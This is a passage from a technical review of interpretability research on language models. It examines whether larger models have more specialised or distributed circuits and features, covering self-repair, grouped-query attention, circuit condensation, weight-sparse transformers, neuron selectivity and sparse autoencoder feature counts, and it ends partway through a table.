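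Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models need less suppression because they form the answer in a more specialised way, without an overshoot to correct. They converted the residual stream to logits after every layer. In the four smaller models, the logit difference overshoots its final value and then falls back, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it peaks at the last layer. In the training snapshots of four models, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together.

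They present this as a hypothesis, and their results fit it only partly. The 1.0B and 1.4B models also overshot but released almost no suppression in the second experiment. The overshoot also disappears if the right name is compared with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name. Even if the explanation is correct, it concerns how directly the model arrives at an answer, and no one has shown that the heads involved have fewer other functions.

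These results all come from a single task with a fixed set of sentence templates. If they also held for recognising French, better self-repair would be unlikely to explain the tiny effect of ablating one French neuron in Pythia-6.9B, and the model would more likely be spreading this work over many neurons.

### Removing whole layers

Large models can lose many layers and still perform well, which seems to conflict with the Pythia results. The survey *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Gromov and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B kept a high MMLU score after losing 40% of its layers. That is one model, so it doesn't show that larger models tolerate layer removal better. Even if they did, this would be compatible with the Pythia results, because the number of layers a model can spare is different from the number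 of spare components it has for one task.

Ma and colleagues explain the tolerance by the structure of the residual stream. If a layer adds only a little to the stream, the next layer gets nearly the same input without it. A deep model's computation may be spread over many small steps, so that skipping some of them has little effect. No other layer has to compensate for the missing one. The exceptions are the first and last layers, and removing the last can make performance collapse.

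Suppose a model has 80 layers and does IOI with heads in only ten of them. Removing 32 of the other layers might leave its answers unchanged even if none of the important heads had a backup. A small model might need all its layers, because each contributes to some task, and still have a backup for every name mover. The first model would look redundant in a layer-removal test and fragile when its name movers were ablated, while the small model would show the opposite.

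The measures also differ. MMLU accuracy depends only on whether the correct option scores highest, so that option could lose most of its lead on every question without lowering accuracy. Gupta and colleagues measured the lead itself. Researchers could compare the two kinds of tolerance by removing the same fraction of layers from each Pythia model and measuring, on IOI, how much those layers had contributed directly and how much of that loss reached the output.

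## How architecture and training data change the comparison

In some comparisons between Pythia models, self-repair and circuit size tracked the number of layers and heads at least as closely as they tracked the number of parameters. Some apparent effects of size may therefore come from differences in architecture or training. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layers affects circuits more than the number of parameters does.

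### What else changes with size

The table lists the main differences that can accompany a difference in parameter count.

| Difference | Example | Possible effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 12 layers in Pythia-160M, 32 in Pythia-6.9B | More layers in which to repeat a step or make up for a lost one |
| Number of heads | 144 and 1,024 in the same two models | Ablating one head removes a smaller share of the model |
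| Width | Heads of 64 dimensions in Pythia-410M, 256 in Pythia-1.0B | One wide head may do the work of several narrow ones |
| Attention design | Separate keys and values in Pythia, shared ones in Qwen2.5 | One ablation may disable several heads |
| Training tokens per parameter | Over 4,000 for Pythia-70M, 25 for Pythia-12B | Small models may be further along in training |
| Data mixture and tokenizer | The same throughout Pythia, different in Qwen2.5 | Models may learn different skills, or the same skill from different text |
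| Random seed | Usually one training run per size | A retrained model may use heads in other layers |

Comparisons within the Pythia family hold the attention design, data and tokenizer fixed while the other factors vary, whereas comparisons between families usually let all of them vary.

### Grouped-query attention

In standard multi-head attention (MHA), every head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much the head attends to each position, and the values are what it collects there. Head i computes

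Attnᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ Kᵢᵀ / √d) Vᵢ,

where d is the number of dimensions per head. In grouped-query attention (GQA), several heads share one set of keys and values. If a layer has h query heads and n key-value heads, each key-value head serves r = h/n query heads, and query head i computes

Attnᵢ = softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, with g = i/r rounded down.

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four key-value heads per layer, so query heads 0 to 6 share the first key-value head, 7 to 13 the second, and so on. The seven heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because their queries differ, but they all use the same values. Developers use this design, called grouped-query attention (GQA), to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing them makes this store seven times smaller in Qwen2.5-7B.

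### Counting ablations in Pythia and Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA.

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Query heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 12 | 144 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 384 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 336 |
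| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 784 |

The three tasks were IOI, induction on random tokens and recall of simple facts, such as completing "The capital of France is". For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one by one, most important first, until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The facts came from a list of 493, and Venkatesh tested each model both on all the facts it could recall and on the subset that every model in its family could recall.

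| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

On every task, each Qwen2.5 model needed fewer ablations than any Pythia model. For induction, Qwen2.5-7B needed only six, while Pythia-1.4B, about a fifth of its size, needed 22. Venkatesh concludes that GQA concentrates circuits because much of the computation must pass through a few shared values.

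### No single trend within Pythia

In the Pythia results, the effect of model size depends on the task. From 1.4B to 6.9B, the count rises slightly for IOI and from 22 to 28 for induction. For facts, it falls from 36 to 4 when each model is tested on all the facts it answers correctly, but rises from 50 to 93 when the test is limited to the shared facts.

For the larger Pythia models, the set of facts each model recalled differs greatly from the shared set. Pythia-6.9B recalled 357 facts, but only 84 of them were shared, because Pythia-160M recalled only 91. The shared facts are therefore the easy ones. For Pythia-160M, the two sets are nearly the same, and so are the counts.

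Venkatesh also concludes that GQA circuits are more stable, because the most important heads in Qwen2.5 were the same for both sets while those in the larger Pythia models changed. But Qwen2.5 had a much easier test of stability. The Qwen2.5 models shared 230 facts, 70% to 86% of those each one could recall, while the shared facts made up only 24% of those Pythia-6.9B could recall and 32% for Pythia-1.4B.

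One of the Pythia results is also hard to reconcile with the rest. According to Venkatesh, ablating layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B caused 100% damage on the facts the model knew, yet ablating any single layer caused at most 30% damage on the shared facts. The shared facts are a subset of the facts the model knew, so if these figures describe accuracy, the two results can't both be right.

The count for Pythia-160M on induction isn't informative either, because the model's loss on these sequences was worse than random guessing, so it had no performance to lose. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the same model copied repeated sequences of random tokens with at least 92.9% accuracy, so the failure may be due to Venkatesh's prompts, in which the relevant pair appears only once.

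On the shared facts, Venkatesh had to ablate 94% of all heads in Pythia-160M, 13% in Pythia-1.4B and 9% in Pythia-6.9B. On induction, the share fell from 5.7% in the 1.4B model to 2.7% in the 6.9B. By this measure, both tasks became more concentrated with size, even where the number of heads rose. The edge counts of the copying and agreement circuits showed the same contrast between the smallest and largest models.

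### One ablation, six or seven heads

Venkatesh points out that removing a shared key-value head disables every query head that uses it. The five highest-scoring IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one key-value head. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also share a single key-value head. We would expect this if ablating any of the five removed the same values. The next table therefore counts the query heads that the IOI ablations disabled.

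| Model | Logit difference before ablation | Ablations | Query heads disabled | Share of query heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 5 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 2 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 3 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 1 | 7 | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1 | 6 | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 1 | 7 | 0.9% |

Counted this way, IOI is no more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled from seven query heads, if all six fell in one group, to 42, if each fell in a different group. Pythia-6.9B needed 28, which is within that range. The difference in factual recall is too large to explain this way, at least on the shared facts, where the count is seven query heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 93 in Pythia-6.9B.

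Another weakness of the IOI results is that the Pythia models hardly did the task. Their logit difference of 0.41 makes the right name only 1.5 times as probable as the wrong one, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured differences of about 4 to 5 in Pythia models, including the 1.4B and 6.9B models. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using only 20 sentences. Noise affects the ranking more when each head has a small effect, as in Pythia, and a poor ranking makes a circuit look more distributed than it is.

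### Damage from layer 0

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the heads that mattered most for both IOI and facts were in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on its output, so ablating part of it may damage the whole model. The results suggest this, because in each model the highest-scoring heads for IOI and for facts share a key-value head, even though finding a name in a sentence has little in common with remembering a capital city.

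Venkatesh ablated other heads as controls. For IOI, ablating a random head from a middle layer did no damage, and for facts, ablations in other layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B improved accuracy. These controls show that not every ablation breaks the model, but they don't show that the layer 0 head is specific to these tasks. Showing that would require ablating the same head and measuring the loss on unrelated text, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

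Other work gives reason to expect general damage from disrupting layer 0. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied how models look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Removing layer 0 alone cut accuracy to between 0% and 5% in three models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one from Granite 4.0. These models combine standard attention with linear attention, which needs less compute, so they aren't direct equivalents of Qwen2.5. In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), zeroing any one of the four layer 0 heads in a trained toy model greatly increased its loss, because those heads read the input for the rest of the network.

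A fairer control would ablate other heads from the same layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that in GPT-Neo, ablating random heads from the same layers as the suspected induction group destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from repeated text, while ablating an equal number of random heads from anywhere in the model destroyed 63.5%. Without the same-layer control, a researcher might have attributed the damage from ablating the induction group to those heads in particular.

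### Conflicting figures for the 0.5B model

Venkatesh reports a "phase transition" in how Qwen2.5 recalls facts, a sudden change between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. One passage in the paper gives eight ablations for the 0.5B model and one for each of the two larger models, while another passage and the results table give one for each of the three. If eight is correct, the circuit became more concentrated with size. Otherwise, only its location changed, from layer 4 to layer 0.

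A second result fits eight better. After Venkatesh ablated layers 0 and 4 of the 0.5B model together, the model still had 12.7% accuracy, which the paper interprets as a partial backup. Its original accuracy was about 54%, so it lost 77% of that, just short of the 80% threshold. To reach the threshold, a single head in layer 4 would have to reduce accuracy more than ablating both layers did.

The paper also gives two descriptions of what was ablated in the larger models. Accuracy fell by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. The text attributes these drops to ablating a single key-value head, while the results table attributes them to ablating all of layer 0. Both could be true if the other key-value heads in the layer contribute nothing, but then the paper should report the two ablations separately.

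Except for induction, the Qwen2.5 counts could hardly have shown a trend, because a count of one can't fall any further. If concentration kept increasing with model size, this measure would not detect it.

### Other comparisons of GQA and MHA

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, got the opposite result. They zeroed single heads in six models of 1.5 to 3.2 billion parameters and counted how many correct answers changed. Zeroing the most damaging head changed 43% to 63% of these answers in the models they labelled MHA, and 20% in those they labelled GQA. But they labelled Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B as MHA, while Venkatesh reports that Qwen2.5 uses GQA throughout. If those two are counted as GQA, the GQA models range from 20% to 63% and the two remaining MHA models from 43% to 47%, so the contrast disappears. Each figure also comes from only 30 questions. Usama and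 Chang say the rates reflect how important a head is in general.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) searched for circuits in eight models, seven of them from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, which use GQA. Its graph treats each query head as a separate component, which avoids the grouping problem. Standard searches often kept hundreds of edges. In 19 cases that the paper examined closely, at least seven of which involved GQA models, the circuits had 68 edges or more.

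This is compatible with a bottleneck in layer 0. If a task needs 200 edges that all depend on the output of one early head, ablating that head would leave the model unable to do the task, even though the head alone is far from sufficient for it. Venkatesh's count would be one, while a circuit search would return at least 200 edges.

### What a matched pair of models would show

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the effect of GQA would require matched models. Suppose that developers trained two models with the same layers, query heads, width and data, and that only one of them shared keys and values. Researchers could then run three tests on both:

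1. Ablate the output of one query head at a time, leaving the shared values intact.
2. Ablate a whole key-value group in the GQA model, and the same number of heads from one layer in the MHA model.
3. Measure the loss on unrelated text after each ablation.

If GQA causes models to concentrate a task in fewer heads, the GQA model should still need fewer ablations in the first test. If Venkatesh's result arises only because one ablation disables several heads, the two models should give similar results in the first two tests. Heavy losses in the third test would mean the ablated heads serve the whole model. If the models don't differ at all, the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5 probably comes from training data or recipe.

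One pair would still not show whether architecture matters more than scale. Researchers would need pairs at two or more sizes, with several seeds each, to compare the gap between designs with the gap between sizes. Training these pairs from scratch would take a lot of compute. Converting trained multi-head models to GQA, as Ainslie and colleagues did when they introduced it in 2023, would take less and would also keep the early training identical.

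### Shrinking a circuit by further training

Training can change the size of a circuit even when a model's architecture and parameter count barely change. Senthil Kumar trained models to do a task through fewer connections. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest 30%.
3. Train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so that the pruned model reproduces the original model's output.
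4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points and loss on other text hardly rises. Otherwise, restore the edges and try a smaller cut.

The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction and completing the documentation of a Python function. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model. On average it was 8.1 times smaller.

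| Task | Average reduction in edges |
|---|---|
| Induction | 18.2 times |
| IOI | 17.7 times |
| Subject-verb agreement | 5.1 times |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times |

The reduction in circuit size comes from training, because the same search without weight updates found circuits 7.4 times larger. Training on IOI made the IOI circuit much easier to find but left the circuits for the other three tasks the same size. Ordinary fine-tuning on a task, without pruning, roughly halved the size of that task's circuit.

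These reductions are as large as many of the differences between model sizes. The agreement circuit, for example, grew about 13-fold from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B. If extra training can change a circuit this much at a fixed model size, a difference between two models of different sizes could also come from their training.

The condensed circuit may not do the task the way the original model did. It gave the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and most of its edges already ranked highly in the original. But the edge count leaves out computation inside the adapter and inside each component, and some of the work may have moved there. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, compared with 61 for an ordinary circuit of similar accuracy. It dropped three of the eight backup name movers, possibly because the intact model doesn't need them.

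### Weight-sparse transformers

Developers can also encourage small circuits from the start of training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They began with a dense model, in which all weights could be non-zero, and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

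To measure circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a fixed loss with every other node held at its average activation. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel of the attention layers or residual stream, which is much finer than a head or MLP block. An edge is one non-zero weight between two nodes.

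At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark. Removing the nodes in a circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

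Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how an edge is defined. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges, because every weight between them is non-zero. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have only ten. The sparse model's circuit is simpler to trace, but the ratio doesn't mean that it uses 16 times fewer neurons.

Gao and colleagues found that making models wider without adding layers improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size. When they also held the number of non-zero weights fixed, the wider models had both lower loss and smaller circuits. This supports the suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that a larger, sparser network can use separate neurons for features that share neurons in a small one. But Gao and colleagues forced their models to have few connections. An ordinary model can use extra width to add more features and connections,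 so its features may still share neurons as it grows.

The method is hard to scale. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. On harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

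In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights in such models have a narrow function. They ablated a weight, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model for a rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

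| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture and data, but only one had a limit on its weights. The limit alone therefore seems to account for a sixfold difference in how many weights have a function that a short rule can describe. Even in the sparse models, most weights could not be described this way, possibly because their function is too complicated for a short rule or their effect is too small to measure.

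### Languages and subjects

Training data may determine which functions get their own neurons. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, compared two ways of dividing text into four domains. One used languages, counting code as a language alongside English, Spanish and Chinese. The other used school and university subjects (quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science). For each MLP neuron, they calculated

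share of domain d = average activation in d / sum of the averages in all four domains,

using the absolute value of the activation. A neuron that is equally active everywhere has a share of 25% in each domain. To reach the 60% that they required of a selective neuron, it must be 4.5 times as active in one domain as in the average of the other three.

In each model, they then ablated the 2% of neurons most selective for one domain and measured the damage to every domain, subtracting the damage from ablating the same number of random neurons. They measured damage to languages in nats, a unit of loss. When the loss rises by one nat, the probability the model assigns to the right token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average.

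| Model | Neurons selective for a language | Damage to the same language (nats) | Damage to the other languages (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65% | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84% | 3.37 | 0.01 |

The neurons for one language could therefore be removed with almost no harm to the others. For subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models reached 60%, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy. The models represented the subject without a separate set of neurons for it.

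Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese and English text consist of different tokens, so training on Chinese mostly adjusts weights that English doesn't use. Questions about biology and physics use largely the same English words, so training on either adjusts the same weights. If this is right, the extent to which a capability has dedicated neurons depends on how distinct its training text is, as well as on how many neurons the model has.

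The idea that separate tokens produce separate neurons was inferred from finished models, not from experiments that varied the training data. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, but in one of them replace every token in the biology passages with a duplicate used only for biology. If the idea is right, only the model with duplicate tokens should have biology neurons that researchers can remove without harming its performance on other subjects.

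The measure of selectivity also favours languages. Suppose a neuron has a background activation of 0.1 in every domain and an activation of 3 on one biology token in 100, perhaps the name of an enzyme. Its average in biology is 0.129, so its share is only 30%, even though it responds strongly to nothing else. A neuron for Chinese can be active on nearly every token of a Chinese text and easily pass 60%. The test shows that no neuron is dedicated to biology as a whole, but there may still be neurons for particular biological terms.

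The neurons for each subject showed some causal specificity, though the subjects were much less cleanly separated than languages. Ablating the neurons for one subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 8 points on the others.

Code neurons also contributed to tasks other than code. Ablating them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than ablating random neurons did. Ablating the English neurons had a smaller effect than ablating the code neurons in all three models. Each test used only 150 problems, so differences of a few points are within the noise, but the difference of 16 to 24 points is much larger.

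### Whether language neurons matter more in larger models

Armstrong and colleagues compare three model sizes, each from a different model family, so their comparison has every confound in the table of differences above. They conclude that language neurons become more important with scale, because the damage rises from 1.82 nats at 1.5B to 3.37 at 7B, while the proportion of selective neurons shows no trend.

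The rise between the smallest and largest models also depends heavily on one language. Ablating the Chinese neurons in Mistral 7B caused 8.58 nats of damage. The average over four languages was 3.37, so the other three averaged only about 1.6, less than the overall average for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5 comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on much more Chinese text than Mistral was. The contrast may therefore reflect the developers' data mixes, with Chinese confined to fewer neurons in a model trained on little of it.

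Ablating 2% of all neurons could do more damage in a larger model even if a single French neuron matters less in Pythia-6.9B, because 2% is over 10,000 neurons in that model and about 250 in Pythia-70M. The larger model could spread a language over more neurons that are, as a group, just as specific to that language. Running the group ablation for French on each size of Pythia would test this while keeping the training data the same.

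## Whether more features mean a richer model or a stronger instrument

None of the neurons that Armstrong and colleagues examined was dedicated to biology, but a subject can have its own direction in a model's activations without having its own neuron. Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have returned millions of features from a single layer. Researchers also decide how many features an SAE can return, so finding more features in a large model than in a small one is evidence that the large model represents more concepts only if they set up the SAEs in a comparable way.

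### How a sparse autoencoder arrives at a number

An SAE leaves the model as it is, unlike the training that produces weight-sparse transformers. It rebuilds each activation vector h from a dictionary of K entries:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of entry i, zᵢ ≥ 0 is how active that entry is, and b is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

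‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active entry, which keeps most entries at zero. Multiplying by the length of dᵢ prevents training from lowering the penalty by making zᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a simpler rule called TopK. For each token, the SAE keeps its k most active entries and sets the others to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active entries directly.

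In both versions the count can't exceed K, even if the model represents more features than that. But it can exceed the number of features in the model, because an extra entry can usually reduce the error a little even if it matches nothing the model uses. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active entry per token, and we would learn nothing about the model from its entries.

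### Splitting and dead entries

A larger SAE dictionary can split one feature into several without any change in the model, which researchers call feature splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes an SAE with about 4,000 entries in which a single feature responds to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, mathematical transforms and the idea of change. An SAE with about 131,000 entries has a separate feature for each of these five. A question about which robots in the franchise are stronger activates the broad feature in the small dictionary, but only the franchise feature among the five in the large one.

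Splitting can make a model look more specialised. If researchers used the small dictionary on a small model and the large dictionary on a large one, they would find narrower features in the large model even if both models represented the same things.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that a small dictionary combines several basic features into one entry to save space, and that an SAE with enough entries and a suitable sparsity should recover the basic features themselves. Splitting would then stop, and the number of features would level off at a value set by the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, however, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew. Each feature may represent a real kind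 of context in which "during" comes next, but a researcher who wants to know how the model produces the word has to group them by hand.

The opposite problem is entries that never activate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that an SAE with fewer entries than the model has concepts will omit or merge some concepts, while one with more will have entries left over. Researchers usually call an entry dead if it stays at zero for about 10 million tokens. As with the dead neurons in OPT, some of these entries may respond to something rare. If a concept comes up once in 100 million tokens, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10 million doesn't contain it.

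But the share of dead entries depends heavily on training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries were dead when they took no precautions, and 7% were dead in their largest SAE when they did. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 entries per layer. One method left 41.2% of the entries dead and another left 3.2%. The second method therefore produced about 32,000 live features per layer, 65% more than the first method's 19,000, because of the training method and not the model.

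### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The two largest SAE studies of 2024 show how much the number of features can vary. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic hasn't published. They found that in an SAE with N live entries, a concept that occurred about once every N tokens had a roughly even chance of having its own feature. The last column applies this rule.

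| Entries | Dead | Live entries | Concept frequency for an even chance of a feature (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 3 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

An SAE would need about a billion live entries to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, 85 times as many as the largest SAE had. If 65% of its entries were again dead, it would need almost three billion in total.

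The number of live features grew elevenfold while the model stayed the same, so the growth reflects only a change in the instrument. The study did show that the model's activations contain directions with clear meanings. One feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and also to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. But the study included no smaller Claude model for comparison, so it can't show whether such features become more common with size.

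Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error depends on the settings. They fitted a formula to SAEs trained on a late layer of GPT-4. For 32 active entries per token it reduces to

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 × K^(−0.163),

where an error of 1 is what the SAE would get by always predicting the average activation. The table gives the formula's values for 32 and for 128 active entries.

| Entries | Error, 32 active | Error, 128 active |
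|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 entries active at a time, halving the removable part of the error takes about 70 times as many entries in total. The rest of the error remains however many entries there are, possibly because some of the activation is noise with no structure to learn. These results describe how well the instrument works on one model.

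In their next experiment, they trained SAEs, each with 32 active entries, on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The larger the model, the more entries the SAE needed to reach the same error, and the more slowly the error fell as they added entries. Since only the model changed, this shows that larger models' activations are harder to describe with a few directions at a time.

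That could mean that larger models represent more concepts overall, or that they represent more concepts at once on each token, so that 32 active entries leave more out. Their activations could also contain a larger share of noise, in which case, according to Gao and colleagues, the error would fall very slowly as the dictionary grows. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

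The number of live entries also doesn't measure how many concepts GPT-4 has. The largest SAE had about 16 million live entries, but when the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE had therefore missed much of the information GPT-4 uses to predict text.

### Features from random weights and repeated runs

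A basic control is to train an SAE on a transformer with random weights. Such a model hasn't learned anything, so features that look meaningful in it must come from the text or the method. Heap and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers of several sizes and found that features from random and trained models scored about equally well on automatic tests of interpretability. One likely reason is that a random network's activations still carry information about the current token, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. A large number of interpretable features is therefore weak evidence of what a model has learned, and an increase with model size suggests a richer model only if it exceeds the increase in random models of the same sizes.

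Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept an SAE's directions near their random starting values and still got scores close to those of fully trained SAEs on several of the usual tests, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Another control is to train the same dictionary twice from different random starting values and count the features that appear in both runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) did this for transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active entries per token. Transcoders are like SAEs except that they predict the output of an MLP block from its input. The paper also counted neuron features, which are entries that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron in the block.

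| Entries | Live entries | Entries that recur in a second run | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| 65,000 | 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 |
| 128,000 | 130,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 |
| 256,000 | 259,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 |
| 1 million | 895,000 | 22,000 | 11,500 |

From the smallest transcoder to the largest, the number of live entries grew 28-fold, but the number that recurred across two runs only doubled. The recurring number seems to level off at about 22,000. That is close to the block's 20,480 signed neurons (10,240 neurons, each of which can be active in a positive or a negative direction). At each size, about half or more of the recurring entries were neuron features. Recurring entries are a small part of the total, as are the neurons that recur in separately trained models.

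The neuron features also account for most of the match between the transcoder's computation and the block's. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small input changes affect the outputs of the transcoder and the real MLP block. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contribution of the neuron features for addition cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%.

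Not all other features are artefacts, though. The researchers searched for features that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security", for which Gurnee and colleagues had needed three Pythia neurons. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. Almost no single neuron passed this test.

Even the number of recurring features depends on the method. A transcoder with 262,000 entries that learned an activation threshold for each entry had 67,000 recurring entries, over three times as many as the TopK version. The number of live entries varied even more. With a million entries and 64 active per token, one training program produced 895,000 live entries for this layer and another produced 111,000. A researcher who used the first program on a large model and the second on a small one would find eight times as many features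 in the large model purely because the programs differed.

### Whether neurons get easier to explain

If larger models have more specialised neurons, short descriptions should fit those neurons better. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write such descriptions from passages marked with a neuron's activations. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The researchers scored each description by how well the predictions matched the real activations. The technique worked less well on larger models, possibly because neurons in later layers are harder to explain.

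Gao and colleagues object that this score depends too much on recall, which is how much of a feature's activity the explanation covers. They describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" gets a high score, although it also predicts activity on every other "stop". If only 5 in 100 occurrences of the word were in those phrases, the explanation would cover all the activity but be wrong 95% of the time. This error inflates scores more for narrower features. It should therefore have raised larger models' scores if their neurons were narrower, so it doesn't explain why those scores were lower. Larger models may have more mixed neurons, or neurons whose function doesn't fit in a short description.

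Later results don't agree on a trend. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used human judges instead of a language model. It collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models and found no effect of model size or dataset size on interpretability. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. But an average can hide a change in a minority of units, such as the shared neurons that Dravid and colleagues found in image models.

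Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a single neuron in a language model could identify each of 113 properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment. They report the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

| Family | Smaller models | Largest model |
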